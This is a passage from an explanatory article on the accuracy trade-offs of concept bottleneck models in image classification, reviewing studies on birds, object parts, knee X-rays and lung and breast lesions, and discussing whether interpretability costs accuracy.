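which is the share of patients with each pattern, multiplied by the share of them who have its most common disease. For these patients it is $0.7\times\tfrac{4}{7}+0.2\times1+0.1\times1=0.7$.

One more finding that separates psoriasis from eczema would raise the 70% ceiling, but a larger network or a million more photographs would not. Adding twenty findings that the two diseases share would increase the number of possible patterns to over eight million and still leave the ceiling at 70%. PartImageNet has the same problem in practice. Its 40 concepts allow about a trillion patterns, but their true values identify only about 12% of the images. A model can exceed such a ceiling only if its units carry information that their names don't cover.

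### Four sources of loss

Missing concepts are one of four reasons why a hard concept model may be less accurate than an ordinary network. The concept predictor also makes mistakes, rounding discards its confidence, and the label predictor may be too simple for the task. Researchers could measure each loss by building a series of models and imposing one more restriction at each step. The accuracies below are made up:

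| Model | Accuracy | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90% | |
| Flexible label predictor, true concept values | 86% | Missing concepts: 4 points |
| Same label predictor, averaged over all patterns by their predicted probabilities | 81% | Concept errors: 5 points |
| Same label predictor, rounded predictions | 79% | Binarisation: 2 points |
| Simple label predictor, rounded predictions | 76% | Too simple a rule: 3 points |

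The label predictors should learn from true concept values. If they learned from predicted probabilities, leaked information could make up for missing concepts and hide part of the accuracy loss. The amount of loss attributed to each step also depends on the order of the steps, because a simple rule may perform better or worse on noisy concept values than on true ones.

The first loss can even be negative. True concept values come from people, who may see things in an image that the network misses. Ma and Gilhuijs measured something close to the second loss by replacing every concept prediction on the wrong side of the threshold with its true value. They did this with their prior-guided model, after training it with concept labels for 10% of patients:

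| Task | AUC with predicted concepts | AUC after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 82.5% | 83.6% |
| Breast calcifications | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| Lung nodules | 76.4% | 90.3% |

For lung nodules, concept errors were clearly the main problem. The uncorrected model's AUC was close to the ordinary network's, and better concept predictions could have raised it far higher. But radiologists had rated both the concepts and the likelihood of cancer, so the "true" concept values may partly reflect their opinion of the diagnosis. For breast masses, correcting the concepts hardly helped, although the model predicted them with a mediocre average AUC of 74.1%. Either the errors affected findings that mattered little, or the predicted values already contained information about malignancy that the concept names didn't cover.

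Binarisation loses the most accuracy when many findings are uncertain, as in the lesion with three findings at a probability of 0.4 each. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) plotted how each concept's score affected the probability of a class. The effect was typically flat at low scores, changed sharply around a threshold and was flat again at high scores. The researchers call a step function a rough approximation to this shape, but it fits the flat parts well, so the loss of accuracy depends on how many images have scores near the threshold.

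A hard model and a soft one may also differ in how easy they are to train, so comparing their accuracy does not isolate the effect of the constraint. Koh and colleagues found that a jointly trained bird model was 80.1% accurate when it passed on logits and 77.6% when it passed on probabilities. A probability contains the same information as its logit, so they suspected that the sigmoid had made training harder.

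### When a weighted sum is too simple

Bénard and colleagues also measured the fourth loss by giving two label predictors the same concept scores from CLIP. One was a sparse linear layer, and the other added up curves, one per concept, extracted from an ensemble of decision trees. The table gives balanced accuracy with an average of 5 or 10 concepts per class.

| Images | Linear, 5 | Curves, 5 | Linear, 10 | Curves, 10 |
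|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, aircraft and boats from above | 90.6% | 94.2% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet | 41.2% | 60.5% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| Birds | 44.1% | 40.4% | 64.5% | 62.6% |

On ImageNet, the linear layer lost 19 points of accuracy with five concepts per class but only 5 points with ten, perhaps partly because extra concepts can compensate for the lack of a curve. To test whether the models chose concepts for such indirect reasons, the researchers added decoys made from noise and the real concepts' scores. With five concepts per class on ImageNet, decoys made up 72% of the linear layer's choices and 4% of those made by the model with curves. On bird photographs, the model with curves did slightly worse, which the researchers attributed to having only about 30 photographs per species.

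These results do not carry over to hard concepts. A Boolean concept has only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points:

$$h(c)=h(0)+\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)\,c.$$

Fitting a curve to each finding therefore adds nothing to a linear layer that receives 0s and 1s. Such a layer is too simple only when findings interact, as in the earlier example of a scar beside an ulcer.

### Knees and birds in 2020

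Koh and colleagues revived concept bottlenecks and compared them with ordinary networks on the same images. The knee column gives the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3, so lower is better.

| Model | Knee error | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |
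| Ordinary network that also learned the concepts | 0.425 | 83.8% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and two of the three versions did slightly better than the ordinary network. The sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. But this result is weak evidence about Boolean layers, because all ten knee concepts were grades, which the model passed on as continuous numbers. Radiologists also use those findings to assign the arthritis grade, so the list was bound to contain most of the information required to predict it.

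A short calculation by Koh and colleagues suggests why a bottleneck can help. They assume that the concepts are a noisy linear function of $d$ inputs and that the label is a noisy linear function of $k$ concepts. With plenty of training data, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess error to the ordinary model's is at most

$$\frac{k/d+r}{1+r},$$

where $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by that of the noise in the label. Excess error is the part that comes from having limited training data. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the label, the ratio is at most $0.11/1.1$, or 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the limit rises to about 0.5. The advantage comes from the extra labels, which are more reliable than the diagnosis and divide a hard problem into easier ones. The calculation assumes that no concept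 is missing.

On birds, every bottleneck model lost accuracy, from 2.4 points with joint training to 6.8 with sequential training. The loss came from requiring each unit to match a named attribute. The sequential model got 3.4% of attributes wrong, or about four of the 112 for a typical bird, and those errors carried over to its species predictions. The
 attribute list didn't cause the loss, because the true attributes are enough to identify every species. The small number of units had little effect. The ordinary network in the table also had a layer with one unnamed unit per attribute, and removing that layer changed its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

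The last row of the table is the fairest comparison, because that network learns the concepts as a side task and so has the same labels as the bottlenecks without the constraint. The ordinary network never receives concept labels, so comparing it with the bottlenecks mixes the benefit of extra labels with the accuracy lost to the constraint. On birds, the joint bottleneck trails the side-task network by 3.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the ordinary network. On knees, the bottlenecks' small lead over the ordinary network is no longer clear against the side-task network.

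### Birds and object parts in 2026

The comparison by Alshami and colleagues in November 2026 used the same type of network for every model and included three hard ones:

| | Birds | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|
| Hard models | 72–73% | 52–70% |
| Soft models | 70–74% | 80–83% |
| Ordinary network | 73% | 89% |
| Classes | 200 | 20 |
| Concepts | 112 | 89 |

On birds, neither the bottleneck nor binarisation seems to reduce accuracy. On Pascal-Part, the best hard model scored 19 points below the ordinary network, even though the hard models got 96% to 97% of the concepts right.

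The difference comes from what the concepts describe. Each bird species has its own fixed list of attributes, which identifies it. Pascal-Part has more concepts per class, but they are parts such as "head", "torso" and "left ear", which many animals share. A head is present in 1,437 of the 2,358 training images, and a cow and a sheep photographed from the same side can have identical lists. Pascal-Part's concepts also appear to include no parts of boats, chairs, sofas or dining tables, four of the 20 classes in the Pascal collection. If so, photographs of all four have the same true pattern, with every concept absent.

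Missing concepts can't explain all of the lost accuracy, though. Two of the hard models had the same concept list and the same concept accuracy, but one was 70% accurate and the other 52%. They differ only in whether they estimate the links between concepts separately for each image or once for all images. Alshami and colleagues mention difficulties in training hard models. They trained a label predictor on the true concept values for PartImageNet but report no such test for Pascal-Part, so it is unclear how much of the 19-point gap a perfect concept predictor could close.

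The high accuracy of the soft models also does not prove that named concepts are enough. The minimal bottleneck was the most accurate bottleneck on both datasets, but its concept accuracy was only 72% on birds and 77% on Pascal-Part, while the others scored at least 95%.

The tie on birds also depends on the weakness of the ordinary network used for comparison. That network was 73% accurate, while the one in Koh and colleagues' 2020 experiments, which had a different design, was 82.5% accurate. Even the least accurate of the 2020 bottlenecks, at 75.7%, did better than every model in the 2026 comparison. A bottleneck can match a network that leaves much of the information in the photographs unused and still be less accurate than a better network.

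### Medical images

Several medical studies from 2026 compare concept models with less restricted ones on the same data. Most use soft or graded concepts, so they measure the accuracy lost by naming findings, not the full loss from a Boolean layer.

Ali and colleagues trained several versions of their network on lung nodules and compared them on 162 validation nodules, 114 benign and 48 malignant. They set each version's threshold to detect 44 of the malignant nodules. The number of false alarms can be calculated from the specificities they report.

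| Version | AUC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed features only | 95.3% | 10 |
| Eight named properties only | 94.4% | 22 |
| Both, but without concept labels in training | 90.6% | 31 |

Restricting the classifier to named properties lowered AUC by less than one point, but it more than doubled the number of false alarms at the threshold a doctor might use. The network in the third row, which never saw the concept labels, did worse than the restricted one, so the labels helped more than the constraint hurt. Each version was trained only once, so a difference of 12 nodules in such a small set could shrink in another run.

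Ma and Gilhuijs report that concept models with few concept labels stayed close to ordinary networks, but the concept scores make this less impressive. These are average AUCs over training with concept labels for 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of patients:

| Task | Standard: diagnosis | Standard: concepts | With priors: diagnosis | With priors: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 81.9% | 58.5% | 82.5% | 71.6% |
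| Breast calcifications | 76.3% | 61.5% | 75.8% | 75.7% |
| Lung nodules | 67.2% | 54.7% | 77.3% | 62.9% |

For breast masses, the standard model diagnosed nearly as well as the one with priors, although its concept units were little more accurate than guessing, which would score 50%. The label predictor received probabilities, and because few concept labels constrained the units, they could encode any information that helped the diagnosis. A small gap in accuracy is of little use if the named findings are mostly wrong.

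In *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026) started from two large networks that other researchers had trained on CT scans. For each network, they trained a model to predict eight properties that radiologists rate and then to estimate malignancy from those properties and the nodule's size. On scans from a hospital whose images they had not used in training, the two models had AUCs of 72% and 73%, compared with 60% and 67% for classifiers that used the networks' raw features. Nodule size probably explains this difference, because the raw-feature classifiers didn't receive it, and size alone had an AUC of 73%. Adding the properties to size brought no measurable improvement. The models predicted the properties poorly, explaining at most 24% of the variation in radiologists' ratings.

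*Certified, Not Explained* (2026) predicted before its experiments that a bottleneck would lower AUC by at most one or two points. The actual drop was 2.7 points, which was statistically significant in two of three training runs. The paper considers poor concept predictions the larger weakness of its model. A deeper version raised the average concept AUC from 74.4% to 77.6% but improved the diagnosis by only 0.8 points, just short of the one-point target set in advance.

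Two other studies report no loss. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* describes a 62-concept model for colonoscopy images, with an F1 of 95.2%, comparable to that of an ordinary network. BioMedCLIP guides those concepts, and it was unreliable at detecting findings in blood cells and moles, so the score is stronger evidence that the classifications are accurate than that the concepts match their names. In *DDxBasis* (2026), an interpretable bottleneck was the most accurate of the compared models on all five medical tasks. All the models used large image networks without retraining them. Much of the lead came from combining information from different parts of the image better, which a model without a bottleneck could also do. Models that explain their answers by comparing an image with typical examples scored below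 a standard classifier in 8 of 10 comparisons.

### Is there a trade-off?

Cynthia Rudin, who heads the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University, is a prominent critic of the idea that models must lose accuracy to be interpretable. In the SPIE interview *Beyond the black box* (2024), she says interpretability is possible "in many domains without sacrificing accuracy". Part of her case is the Rashomon effect, in which many different models often fit the same dataset about equally well. Some of those models may be simple enough to read. Her lab has found a way to list all the good sparse decision trees for a dataset, so researchers can search the list for one that is also fair or leaves out a particular variable.

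This argument is strongest for tables of data, such as hospital records, where the columns already have names and the only question is how simple a function of them can be. It is a reason to expect the fourth of the four losses to be small. A concept layer for images also discards everything in the picture that the list doesn't mention. Many good models use the whole picture, but that doesn't imply that one of them needs only seven findings.

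Rudin's own work on images also uses a looser constraint. The networks she describes compare a new image with several typical ones and show the similarities, so nobody has to list the relevant findings in advance. She hopes radiologists will learn something new from such models. A model restricted to a fixed list of established findings can reveal new combinations of them, but not a new finding.

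*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), by contrast, says that concept bottlenecks often reduce accuracy. It proposes distillation rather than unnamed units, which would make the model less interpretable. In distillation, the label predictor learns to imitate the answers of an ordinary network, called the teacher. This could help with the fourth loss, because the teacher's probabilities contain more detail than a single correct label. Distillation can't make up for missing concepts, though. If the label predictor receives "plaque, scale, no ulcer" for both psoriasis and eczema, it must give them the same answer, however well the teacher distinguishes them.

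The evidence for and against a trade-off comes from different kinds of task. The evidence against it is strongest where the concepts practically define the label, as they do for arthritis grades and for bird species that each have a fixed list of concepts. The seven-point clinical checklist, by contrast, defines only its own score, not whether a mole is a melanoma.

The loss of accuracy is clearest where the label depends on details missing from the concept list, as with object parts. Skin lesions may be another example, since the model that De Santis and colleagues built from a network's own features lost 6.6 points with five concepts per decision. Better modelling of the links between findings can recover some accuracy, as Park's profiles did on birds, but only accuracy lost to concept errors and rounding. There is no general answer to whether interpretability reduces accuracy, but a hospital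 can find out for its own task by having experts label the findings in a few hundred images and testing how well those labels predict the confirmed diagnosis.

### When average accuracy misleads

Most of these comparisons use test images from the same source as the training images. In a harsher test, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and gave each species its own type of background during training, so that all robins might appear against the sky. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The bottlenecks had been less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered photographs, but here they identified 50% to 52% of the birds and the ordinary network only 37%. A black wing occurs in many species, so it appeared against many backgrounds during training, which made the background a poor clue to wing colour.

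The researchers deliberately gave every species in this test a misleading background, and they warn that the result depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing. A concept layer gives no protection if the shortcut is tied to the concepts. For example, if one hospital's scanner blurs the edges of nodules, the unit for "poorly defined margin" will be wrong for many of that hospital's patients.

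Differences between hospitals can be much larger than differences between designs. The full model of Ali and colleagues, which uses both named properties and unnamed features, had an AUC of 94.4% on test scans from its original collection and 78.7% on scans from another. It found 87% of the malignant nodules in the first set and 64% in the second. Replacing its predicted properties with the radiologists' ratings changed none of its diagnoses, so the model hardly used its concepts and the fall doesn't show that concepts fail to transfer. But when AUC can fall by almost 16 points on new scans, a one-point gap on familiar ones is a poor reason to choose one design over another. On unfamiliar skin photographs, the rule-based model of Gao and colleagues had the higher accuracy but probably missed more cancers, so a hospital should check which errors a model makes as well as how many.

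It also matters whether anyone can catch the errors. In the example with four skin diseases, the model is wrong about 30 of 100 patients, but all 30 have a raised plaque with scale. If the concept predictions are right, a clinic could send everyone with that pattern for another test and rely on the model for the rest. An ordinary network that is wrong about 10 patients is more accurate, but its errors may be spread across all four diseases with no recorded pattern to identify them.

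When a doctor reviews every answer, the accuracy of the final diagnosis is

$$a(1-o)+(1-a)s,$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy, $s$ is the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and $o$ is the share of its right answers that the doctor wrongly overturns. Suppose an ordinary network is 90% accurate, and a doctor corrects 10% of its errors and overturns no right answers. The final accuracy is 91%. With a concept model that is 87% accurate, the doctor would have to correct 31% of the errors to do as well. If reading the findings also leads the doctor to overturn 2% of the right answers, that requirement rises to 44%. Named findings may make such a high rate possible, but to find out, researchers would have to measure $s$ and $o$ for both kinds of model, with the same doctors and comparable cases.
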